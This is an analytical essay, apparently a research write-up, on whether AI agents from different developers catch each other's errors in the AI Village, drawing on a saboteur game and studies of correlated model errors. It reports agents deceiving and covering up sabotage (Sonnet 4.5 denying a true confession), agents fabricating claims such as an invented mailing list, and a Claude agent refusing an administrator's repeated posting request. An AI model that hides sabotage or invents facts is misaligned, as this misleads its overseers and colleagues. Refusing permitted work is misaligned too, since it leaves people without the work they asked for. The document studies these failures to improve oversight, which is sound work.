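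Only a lower limit is available for the share of innocent agents accused. Twelve agents over seven days had 84 turns in total, about 70 of them as a villager, and the group expelled an innocent agent in one or two of those 70. That is 1% to 3%, not counting accusations that Tekofsky leaves out or that never reached a vote.

None of this evidence supports a ranking of developers. The saboteurs in all seven turns were Claudes. GPT-5.1 rolled a 1 on the first day but backed out and added nothing, though Tekofsky still lists it among the saboteurs that the group caught. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 never rolled a 1, so any accusation against either of them would have been false. A researcher with access to AI Village's dataset could make a full count by family, because it gives the speaker and chat room of every message. They could identify the expelled agents from the separate room and find their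 roles in the debriefs.

Some false alarms were about a piece of work and never came to a vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed one proposed change using a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of the code. It announced "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE" and closed the proposal. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the diff was misleading, and the next morning Gemini took the blame and said it would revive the proposal. The profile does not name the author of the change, who may or may not have been an agent from another developer.

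### A message in GPT-5's spaces

GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and was rather quiet, which made the other agents wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined a badly indented script that GPT-5 had written. Kozobarich describes how DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the uneven spacing, obtained the string "EGGEEEGEEGGEEG", and treated it as a possible hidden signature. The script did not mention an egg, and the spacing encoded nothing.

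DeepSeek accused GPT-5, a model from another developer, of being a saboteur. Most of the support for the accusation also came from outside OpenAI, though Tekofsky reports that every other agent went along with it, which would include the two other OpenAI models. GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur.

The string was weak evidence that GPT-5 was a saboteur. Of the 16,384 possible 14-letter strings that use only E and G, 14,788 contain "EGG", so a random string would contain it about 90% of the time. Even if a guilty GPT-5 had been certain to leave such a string, finding it should have raised the probability that GPT-5 was a saboteur only from the 17% given by the die to 18%. Real indentation is not random, so these figures are only a guide, but any agent could have shown the same weakness by trying DeepSeek's method on a file of its own.

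If both accounts number the days the same way, Claude Code was an undetected saboteur that day and joined the unanimous vote against GPT-5. It would have benefited from another agent being blamed.

Tekofsky sees DeepSeek as the driving force, and its assertive manner may have helped. In later figures from AI Digest, DeepSeek sends more messages per hour and directs others more than any other agent in its chat room. But the agents were just as unanimous when Claude Code's check exposed Opus 4.5, and that time they were right. A viewer therefore could not have told the true accusation from the false one by counting how many agents agreed.

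### Sonnet 4.5's confession

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself away by mentioning in a routine progress update to the group chat that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 immediately pointed this out, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, and Sonnet replied "Internal memory ≠ chat messages", by which it meant that the others had confused its private notes with the public chat.

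The admission had been true, so the denial was false. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both correctly challenged it, but some agents could not find the original message and began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5, which had first spotted the confession, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". According to Kozobarich, the group had lost confidence in its own records by the end of the day.

All three agents that Kozobarich names are Claudes, so the challenge and its withdrawal took place within one model family. She does not say which other agents shared the doubt, but only half the group were Claudes, so some of the doubters may well have been models from other developers.

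If an agent couldn't find the message, that was weak evidence that the message didn't exist, because older chat messages drop out of the agent's prompt. The agents compared incomplete views of the same chat and gave more weight to what was missing from those views than to a timestamped log.

Sonnet may have lied, since the rules told saboteurs to hide their role. It may also have believed its denial, if its own message had dropped out of its prompt and it could see the die roll only in its memory file.

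A denial alone did not usually save an agent. Opus 4.5 defended its additions when it was a saboteur, Claude Code blamed a technical fault, and the group expelled them both. Sonnet also offered a reason why honest colleagues might remember a message that had never existed. Adam had given a similar explanation of the mailing list in June 2025, and his was true. Such an explanation can sound just as convincing when it is false, so checking the log was the only way to tell.

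Kozobarich gives no date for the confession, and Sonnet was a saboteur at least twice. According to Tekofsky, it refused to sabotage the first time, and on 11 March it inserted its egg. Claude Code wrote in its notes for 11 March that Sonnet "escaped detection", which suggests that the confession came from the earlier turn. If the confession does date from 11 March, the agents persuaded themselves to drop a correct accusation and let a saboteur finish its work.

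### Claude Code's technical fault

During the game Claude Code had a technical failure, and the other agents voted it out as a result. The next day an organiser told them that the fault had been real. Kozobarich reports that they acknowledged this and decided to let their vote stand. One agent later recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

It is unclear whether the accusation came from another Claude or from another developer's model. At least one vote against Claude Code very likely came from another developer's model, because there were only five other Claudes, too few for a majority if all the agents voted.

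The agents had unusually good reasons to believe Claude Code. AI Digest reports that a restriction on its account had hidden its pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from everyone else. Other agents had resubmitted its work under their own accounts so the group could use it. Google's sign-in had also blocked it for hours at a time. Perhaps this history made the agents more suspicious of Claude Code during the game, because a saboteur who needed an excuse would naturally choose a familiar one. After the organiser had spoken, they no longer had any basis for that suspicion.

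The agents had nothing to lose by admitting the mistake, since an expulsion lasted only for the day and Claude Code was already free to come back. They accepted the correction, unlike the human corrections about a mailing list that they had disbelieved and rejected in 2025, but they kept the verdict that it undermined. The note in memory went further than the vote, turning a suspicion about a fault into a statement that Claude Code had lied. Any agent that relied on the note in a later session would have had less reason to believe Claude Code's next report of a problem.

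Claude Code may have been a saboteur that day, since its die roll gave it a one in six chance. If it was, the vote would count as correct, even though the agents had expelled it for something that was true.

### From the game to ordinary work

Success in this game need not carry over to reviewing ordinary claims, where errors may be rarer. Suppose 2 of 12 agents in a hypothetical game are saboteurs, and the group accuses 60% of saboteurs and 10% of villagers. On average, it makes 1.2 correct accusations and 1 false one, so about 55% of its accusations are right. If the same agents review 100 ordinary claims, of which 2 are false, and challenge 60% of the false claims and 10% of the sound ones, they make on average 1.2 correct challenges and 9.8 incorrect ones. Only about 11% of their challenges are then right.

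In general, let p be the share of claims that are false, c the share of errors caught and f the share of sound claims challenged. Then:

share of challenges that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

If 2% of claims are false and reviewers catch 60% of errors, they would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.2% before half of their challenges were right. Requiring two agents to object independently before the group acts also raises the share of challenges that are right, from 11% to 42%. The group then challenges only 1% of sound claims, but it catches 36% of errors instead of 60%. If the second agent only repeats the first agent's objection, as the agents seem to have done with DeepSeek's, the share stays at 11%.

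Errors are sometimes common, though. More than half of the Claudes' outreach emails in autumn 2025 contained false statements. At an error rate of 50%, the same hypothetical reviewers would be right in six out of seven challenges. Challenging those emails would therefore have led to few false accusations, but the agents showed hardly any suspicion of them.

The agents' rates would probably change with the number of errors. The organisers had told the agents in the game that some colleagues were working against them, and how likely that was. Without that warning, GPT-5's silence and Claude Code's fault would have looked like the technical trouble that Village agents have all the time. The following week, from 16 March, the agents tested and improved the same game in two teams without saboteurs. According to AI Digest's *Test your game* (2026), one agent spent most of that week fighting bugs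 that did not exist, because its browser was showing it old copies of the pages. Its reports were also false alarms, but they were about the software rather than a colleague.

False alarms occur in ordinary cooperation between agents. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes that model as a compulsive verifier that tests other agents' fixes and scripts. Sometimes it is right, and sometimes it raises a false alarm and apologises. The profile doesn't count how often each happens. Opus 4.5's hacking scare of August 2026 was another false alarm.

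It can also be hard to tell whether a challenge is a false alarm at all. Later in 2026 GPT-5.1 corrected Gemini 3.1 Pro for the way it was replying to humans, and Gemini insisted that its own prompt allowed it. The agents had separate goals by then and could not read each other's prompts, so GPT-5.1 had no way to check. On 3 November an organiser did tell Gemini to stop posting on Twitter and contacting people, but her reason was that its messages were repetitive, which does not settle whether GPT-5.1 had been right earlier. (AI Digest reports both events.)

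Controlled deception games share some of the Village game's limits. *Among Us* (2025) had language-model agents play a game in which crewmates try to identify impostors, and gave them separate chess-style ratings for deceiving and for detecting deception. Frontier models were relatively better at deceiving than at detecting. A single detection rating does not distinguish an agent that misses impostors from one that accuses crewmates, although these faults need different remedies. The impostors also mean to deceive, whereas most errors in the Village are confabulations. DeepSeek and Opus 5 admitted their errors when a colleague showed them the evidence, but an impostor has good reason not to admit to being one.

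The frequency of accusations in the saboteur game is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work. The way the agents handled evidence is probably a better guide, because they had behaved similarly when no one had told them to be suspicious. They had accepted o3's mailing list and Sonnet 4.5's account of Heifer without asking for proof, just as they accepted DeepSeek's string. Opus 4.5's apology has no parallel among the earlier cases, but that may be because withdrawn objections are hard to find. In the game, a debrief eventually revealed the saboteurs, but when an agent drops a correct objection in ordinary work, the chat ends with everyone in agreement, and someone has to recheck the original claim to discover that the objection was right.

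## Whether different models make different errors

In the saboteur game, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed Sonnet 4.5's confession, pointed it out and then apologised for doing so. An agent has to do more than notice an error for the group to correct it. The usual argument for mixing developers covers only noticing, since it says that different models have different blind spots and so one will see what another misses. A complete argument needs five premises about the second agent.

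1. It sees the false claim.
2. It does not share the error.
3. It checks the claim.
4. It speaks up about what it finds.
5. The others believe it.

Invented values show how the premises combine. Suppose a false claim reaches a second agent 90% of the time and the agent is free of the error in 80% of those cases. It then checks the claim 60% of the time, speaks up 70% of the time and convinces the group 80% of the time. Each value is conditional on the steps before it, so the 60% is the chance that the agent checks a claim that it has seen and does not get wrong itself. The group then corrects about a quarter of its false claims:

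0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 24%

If no two agents shared an error, the result would rise to 30%. If they shared errors as before but checked 90% of claims instead of 60%, it would rise to 36%. Both figures hold only if the other values stay the same, which is doubtful, since colleagues may listen less to an agent that objects more often.

Mixing developers helps most where shared errors are the main obstacle to correction. If only 30% of second agents were free of the first agent's error, removing shared errors would more than triple the number of corrections, because raising a step's success rate to 100% multiplies the result by one over the old rate.

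Whether an agent sees a claim depends more on the platform than on the model. Village agents read what others post in their own chat room but not each other's emails. The Claude agents made their wildest claims about Heifer in emails, so 90% would be far too high for claims like those.

### How often two models fail on the same question

When model B reviews model A's work, we can tell whether they share errors by comparing B's overall error rate with its error rate on the questions A got wrong. If both rates are 10%, A's mistakes give no information about B's. If B is wrong on half of the questions A got wrong, it is useless as a reviewer for half of A's errors.

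The best-known study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, while picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks.

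These percentages leave out the questions that only one of the models got wrong, so they don't show how often B avoids A's error. For that, one can use the correlation between two models' errors, which is 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if their failures are independent. If both models have the error rate e and their errors correlate at ρ, then:

P(B wrong, given that A is wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e)

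*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured such correlations for 15 models from nine developers. Seven of these have also been agents in the Village, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column of the table gives the formula's results using Chen's correlations, for two hypothetical models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Pair | Correlation of errors | Chance that B is wrong when A is |
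|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the same model | 0.80 | 82% |
| Different models of similar quality, same test | 0.42 | 48% |
| Same developer, four general tests | 0.53 | 58% |
| Different developers, four general tests | 0.46 | 51% |
| Same developer, MMLU-Pro (a harder test) | 0.40 | 46% |
| Different developers, MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 44% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 10% |

Replacing a copy of the same model with a different model helps a lot, even if both come from the same developer. Choosing a model from another developer instead adds much less, and the difference on MMLU-Pro could easily be chance because Chen used at most 200 questions there. The Village nearly always runs one instance of each model, so it already gets most of the benefit, even between two different Claude models.

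Other work confirms that a second answer from the same model adds little. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on mortgage applications, gave models two versions of each task. Depending on the model, an error on the second version was 3 to 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a success. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. For 77% of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

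On multiple-choice questions, a reviewer that is wrong may still give a different wrong answer. If the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm applied to two developers' models with a 51% chance of failing together, B would repeat A's exact answer for about 31% of A's errors, be right for 49%, and give a different wrong answer for the remaining 20%. This calculation is crude because it combines two sets of models, but it suggests that the invented 80% for being free of the error is a little high. Many Village claims also allow only a yes or a no, so any agent that is wrong about whether a mailing list exists, for example, makes the same error as o3.

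### Do better models share more errors?

Two models that are nearly always right also agree nearly always, so a fair comparison has to correct for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that does this. If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 88%, the excess is 6 points out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.33. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

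Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

Kim and colleagues found the same trend in two datasets after controlling for developer, but its size depended heavily on which models they compared. On Helm, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, having the same developer added 7 points, having the same base architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added only about 1. Models from different developers may also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the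 same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a link between them.

Most of these models are now old, but newer results mostly point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge other systems' work. The errors of their ten main judges correlated at 0.21 on average, which made the ten worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

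10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

Ding's results fit the trend less well. In an exploratory comparison, GPT models chose the same wrong answers as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 more often than chance would explain. Their overlap with Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, was not clearly above chance.

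The most striking correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because when something happens that everybody had good reason to think unlikely, all forecasters have a large error at once, even if they shared no mistake in reasoning. These correlations are therefore a poor guide to how often one agent would miss another's false statement.

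Other evidence suggests that models remain quite different. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to 16% to 38% of its questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 closed questions. All 15 were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on 5. On the other 205, some models were right and others were wrong, so most questions that some models missed were answered correctly by others. But on 22 of those 205, at most three models were right, and a majority vote would have rejected their answers.

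These findings are compatible with highly correlated errors, because two models can make the same errors far more often than chance predicts and still give different answers to a fifth of all questions.

### Finding models that differ more

Similarity in how two models write may be a better guide to whether they will fail together than whether they share a developer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They joined answers from two models and measured how much a compression program could shrink the joined text, which shrinks more when the answers share patterns. They then corrected for how often each character occurs, so that the measure would depend mainly on the order of the characters.

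Tieman and Markou found that models with similar writing styles were more likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. They scored how often two models shared a wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167, and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. When the pairs were ranked by the similarity of their answers' meaning instead, the scores at the two ends of the ranking were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the excess of shared errors over chance, but would not remove it.

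Using a different type of system may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised decision models and general language models graded work against written criteria and made many of the same errors, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's stronger model. The judges may all have read the criteria too literally, for example, or may not have known conventions that the human raters took for granted.

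### Why a larger group needs more diversity

The chain at the start of this section had only one reviewer. If three agents instead go through all the steps independently, with the same probabilities at each step, at least one of them gets the error corrected in 56% of cases. With ten agents, the figure is 94%. If a claim that fools one agent fools all of them, these figures fall to 53% and 78%, and adding agents can't raise them above 80%. Diversity therefore makes little difference with three agents but a large one with ten, at least if the other steps vary independently. In the Village they often don't, because the agents read the same chat and can all assume that a settled point needs no checking.

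Chen argues that correlations between pairs of models are the wrong thing to measure because they cannot show how often every model is wrong. When that happens, no vote or choice among their answers can be right. All 67 models, from 21 developers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

The question format also mattered. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. Village work is more like the second format, since an agent looking at a broken web page has no list of possible causes to choose from. But a question counted among the 10 even if the models gave different wrong answers, and there are many more possible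 wrong answers when models write their own.

Mixing different models can also reduce accuracy when some are weaker than others. In Chen's tests, a simple majority vote among three models scored lower on average than the best of the three, by 2 points on the easier questions and 10 on the harder ones, because the weaker models outvoted the stronger one. Among models of similar quality, a mixed group scored about 2.7 points higher than repeated answers from the best model. The Village has always mixed strong and weak models, so adding another developer's agent there can make a vote less accurate while increasing the chance that at least one agent has the right answer.

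### The coat hanger

At the agents' event in San Francisco on 13 June 2026, a guest called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera, and agents from three developers each misidentified it. According to AI Digest, Gemini 3.5 Flash said it was a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said it was a strap or some cloth, and Claude Opus 4.8 said it was a blank white rectangle.

The three models made different errors, as the argument for a mixed group predicts, but none of them had the right answer. No object is a knife, a strap and a blank rectangle at once, so anyone in the chat could have worked out, without seeing the object, that at least two of the agents were wrong. They could not have told from the contradiction which two, or that the third was wrong as well. A sensible next step would have been to withdraw all three answers and ask Toshi to bring the object closer.

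AI Digest's account mentions no agent that drew this inference. Opus 4.8 told Toshi that the agents "genuinely can't see the room", and a retrospective included a request for a better way to perceive it. Both remarks were about the agents' limited vision in general and didn't mention the contradiction. Opus 4.8 later joked about the coat hanger, but by then everybody knew what it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the account and may have left out a relevant message.

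An agent that had said "our answers conflict, so none of them is reliable" would have caught the error, even without knowing what the object was. Nobody tested three copies of one model, but they might all have seen a knife, leaving no conflict to notice.

*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases and found both different and shared errors. All seven failed 11 of the cases. In one case, one system proposed a two-stage operation and another proposed a single-stage one, but both had missed the finding that decides between them. A doctor comparing their answers would at least have known that something was wrong. On a hip X-ray, however, all seven missed a second fracture, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

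*ClinEdge* goes too far in concluding that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion". On average, both systems in a pair passed or both failed in 74.4% of cases, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. That difference of 7.6 percentage points is less than a quarter of the 33.2 points there would be if both systems always had the same result.

How well disagreement reveals errors also depends on which models are compared. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares signals from a second model with the first model's own uncertainty. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mistral-7B was right 66% of the time and OLMo-7B 39%. On OLMo's answers, Mistral's best signal scored 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty.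 Qwen-7B was right 59% of the time, and on its answers Mistral's best signal scored 0.70, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own uncertainty. These are small models, but the result suggests that a second model helps most when it is much more accurate than the first.

### Errors that agents pick up by reading

In most of these studies, the models answered separately, but in the Village the second agent has usually read the first agent's claim before it forms a view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be very unlikely to have invented a list of exactly 93 contacts on its own, but it came to share o3's belief that one existed. A low correlation between two models' errors on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they will make different errors when they work together. This is the main reason to doubt that benchmark results carry over to the Village, and it fits the Gradient Institute's view that mixing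 models offers only limited protection.

The remedy for a shared error depends on how the agents came to share it. If two models misread the same sentence, either one will probably misread it again, so the group needs a model that reads differently. If one agent simply took another's word for something, it can still find out the truth by opening the file, whichever company built its model, but it no longer has a reason to look.

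Reviewers might adopt fewer of the author's errors if they couldn't see the author's conclusions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier ones' conclusions and only confirmed them. But Song's newer data only weakly support isolating the reviewer. When the same model reviewed its work in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it, it scored 1.5 points better than in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance.

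### What reviewers find when they look

Song's main experiment is the most direct test of mixed review. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and two Gemini models from Google reviewed them in fresh sessions. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

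This is weaker evidence for mixing models than it looks, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below Claude's review of its own work in the original session. Reviews by different models did overlap somewhat less than two reviews by Claude. Of the errors that at least one of the two reviews found, both found 41% when the models differed and 52% when Claude did both.

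The experiment has two other limitations. The errors were planted, so Claude was not looking for the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself, and the experiment may understate the value of a reviewer that tends to make different mistakes. Song also excluded one batch of Claude reviews of uncertain origin and has no raw output for the rest.

Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, although every reviewer was told to look for them. Most Village agents are not told to do this. The invented 60% figure for checking should cover both whether an agent looks for an error and whether it finds it. If reviewers who look find only about half of the errors, 60% is too high.

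A reviewer may also be too lenient with a model that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. An outside reviewer therefore has an advantage in judging answers, but agents might also find its corrections less convincing because it is unlike them. Goel and colleagues did not test that.

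### Copies of Claude, and a source that lies

Agents also have to choose what to check, and copies of one model tend to choose alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. Copies that make the same choices will presumably leave the same claims unchecked.

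Giving copies of the same model different assignments can break this pattern. In another experiment, a team of 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview chose where to search for security flaws in 15 software projects. Other copies worked alone on parts of the code that Anthropic had assigned to them. The team found 266 flaws and the copies working alone found 21, with only 12 found by both. The team used about four times as much computation and searched more widely, so the totals aren't comparable. But it missed nine flaws that the copies with assigned code found.

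Anthropic also tested whether an agent can recognise an unreliable source. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. To do well, the agent had to infer from the contradiction that at least one source was unreliable, which nobody seems to have done about the coat hanger.

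Newer models did better. Claude Mythos 5 made about 85% of its decisions correctly even when a scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But the scouts' reports overlapped by design, which made the liar easier to expose than o3, the only source for its mailing list.

### Speaking up and being believed

The same publication contains the clearest evidence on the last two steps. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and the group could see that the other option was better only by pooling them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

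Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could reach the right answer. The groups failed because the decisive facts either never came up in the discussion or did not change enough votes. The scores alone do not show which was more common.

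The Village may have examples of both failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have known that the claim of Heifer's endorsement was false, since it left the claim out of its own, truthful emails, but no account describes it telling the other agents. Opus 4.5 did tell the others about the saboteur's confession, but some of them doubted it.

All of Anthropic's agents were Claudes, so none of these experiments tests a mixed group. A GPT or Gemini agent might argue harder for a fact that only it had been given, or it might back down just as easily. Researchers could find out by running the same 400 episodes with models from four developers, and again with groups of each model alone. Without the single-model groups, they couldn't tell whether a mixed group did well because its models differed or because one of them was strong, as may have been the case with GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment.

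Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical would help against a lying source but hurt when a lone colleague has the decisive fact. But Mythos 5 was the best model at both tasks, so better judgement can improve both at once. Even if more capable models share more errors, a group of them might therefore correct more false claims. Suppose that more capable agents are free of each other's errors only 70% of the time instead of 80%, but speak up 90% of the time and, when they do, convince the group 90% of the time. With the other invented values unchanged, the group corrects 31% of its false claims instead of 24%, even though its members share more errors.

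## How much single episodes can prove

Nobody has measured how often a Village agent checks another agent's claim, or how often it reports what it finds. The evidence consists of individual episodes, and how much they prove depends on what we mean by "agents from different developers catch each other's errors". The phrase can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the one before.

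| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the Village has |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened | One episode with a record of the false claim, the truth and the catch | Several good cases |
| It happens often | The share of false claims that another agent catches, in a fair sample | Transcripts, but no count |
| It happens more across families than within them | That share for both kinds of pair, under similar conditions | Transcripts, but few similar conditions |
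| The difference between families causes it | Groups that differ in nothing else | Nothing |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recount of the votes on o3's leadership is enough to support the weakest claim. A single episode can also show cause and effect without a control group, if the record is detailed. The name of Sonnet's empty file included 93, a number o3 had invented, so o3's remark almost certainly led Sonnet to create the file. But the file doesn't show whether Sonnet would have questioned the same remark from another Claude.

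Nobody can say that catches are common without knowing how many errors there were to catch. Ten documented catches would be a large share if the agents had made 20 false claims in all, but a tiny share if they had made 2,000.

To compare same-family and cross-family reviewers, we need to know how many errors each group saw. Same-family reviewers could be better at catching errors even though nine of the ten catches in the earlier table crossed families. Suppose cross-family reviewers see 900 false claims and catch 9, while same-family reviewers see 50 and catch 1. Nine of the ten catches then cross families, although same-family reviewers catch 2% of the errors they see and cross-family reviewers catch only 1%.

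### The missing count

According to Tekofsky, the organisers had noticed no clear case of a planned fabrication before their systematic search found 64. That search didn't cover cases where one agent caught another's error. Most of the known cases come from casual reading, so there are probably many more.

Some catches are reported only in general terms. In AI Digest's history of the four-month goal of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes that the last days of October were "largely agents correcting each other's digits", and gives two examples. Readers can't tell from this how many corrections the agents made.

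The level of detail also varies within that history. The goal ran for 742 hours with at least 22 agents, and the history covers their more than 16,000 hours of work in under 3,000 words. (AI Digest labels the 742 "agent hours", but 90 weekdays of eight hours come to 720, so the figure evidently counts the hours during which the Village ran.) Well over a third of the text covers the last two weeks, which also account for five of the six catches from this goal in the earlier table. The agents may have become better reviewers by then, but the history would give the same impression if they had caught errors at a steady rate throughout.

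Striking failures also get more attention than quiet successes. At least four accounts retell the story of the mailing list, and AI Digest subtitles the July 2026 highlights on its front page "The best threads of the month". When Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the wrong street number for the June event, nothing went wrong, so there was little to write about. Writers probably leave out many routine catches like this, which makes the agents look worse than they are. Undiscovered errors, which no account can include, make the agents look better than they are, and we don't know which effect is larger.

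Some inaccuracies in the Claude-written goal histories are trivial. Claude Sonnet 4.5's history of the 2025 event in AI Digest gives about 25 guests, while Tekofsky gives 23. A more serious worry is that a Claude might consider catches by Claudes more worth reporting than catches by other agents. The ten catches in the table don't suggest this, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents each took part in five of them, but the table can't show catches that a Claude left out.

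### One agent is not a family

DeepSeek-V3.2's false reports make up a large part of the 2026 record, and they all come from one agent with one memory file. A second DeepSeek-V3.2 with an empty memory might have behaved quite differently, and so might the next DeepSeek model. We could learn a lot about this agent from a hundred of its errors, but rather little about DeepSeek's models in general.

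The only direct comparison is between the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Binksmith writes that the organisers noticed no major difference in competence between them over four months. This is mildly reassuring, but the organisers were comparing general ability, and two agents are a small sample.

Agents from different developers also differ in age, job and tools. Claude Opus 4.8, which exposed DeepSeek's GitHub comments, came from another developer, but it was also months newer and had a different job and better tools. Any of these differences might explain the catch. GPT-6.1 Terra, which found many of Claude Opus 5's errors, was in the Village as an "anthropologist", so it had a reason to read what other agents wrote.

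The chat rooms also make it harder to compare pairs from the same developer with mixed pairs. The #best room never holds two agents from one developer, so in weeks with two rooms, every pair from the same developer is in #rest, among older and smaller models. If agents in #best caught more errors, that might be only because they are better models. During the four months of individual goals, all the agents shared one room, which removes that problem, but each agent had a different job.

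What looks like a trait of a model family can come from the organisers' instructions. In October 2026 an administrator repeatedly told Claude Haiku 5.5 to post on an outside website, and it refused, even after a moderator had approved the post again. According to AI Digest, Claude Fable 5 and a human collaborator later found a passage that explained the refusal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives. Only the Claudes had this passage. Without knowing about it, an observer could easily have attributed the refusal to Claude's character. A short passage like this could also affect how readily an agent challenges another agent.

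Humans also influenced the number of corrections. On 12 August 2026 the organiser Adam asked every agent to audit whether its work served its goal, and AI Digest reports self-corrections throughout the Village. A count of corrections that week would reflect Adam's message as well as the agents' own habits. The organisers also changed which errors were possible, because agents must now request approval before contacting a stranger. Binksmith attributes this rule to the agents' habit of overestimating how much their messages would help the recipient. The outreach emails of autumn 2025 contained more known falsehoods than anything else the agents wrote, so catch rates from 2025 and 2026 would cover different kinds of error.

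### What the organisers have compared

Tekofsky, one of the organisers, calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment" and warns that another run might turn out entirely differently. Comparing the two fundraisers, Tekofsky adds that real-world events can't be repeated neatly, since the first fundraiser by AI agents can happen only once.

The organisers have nonetheless made a few small comparisons. In a gaming contest in 2025, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had found. They had changed one condition between the contests, and a study of model families would have to do the same. The result also shows that agents can spread useful information through a shared chat just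 as easily as o3 spread a false belief through one.

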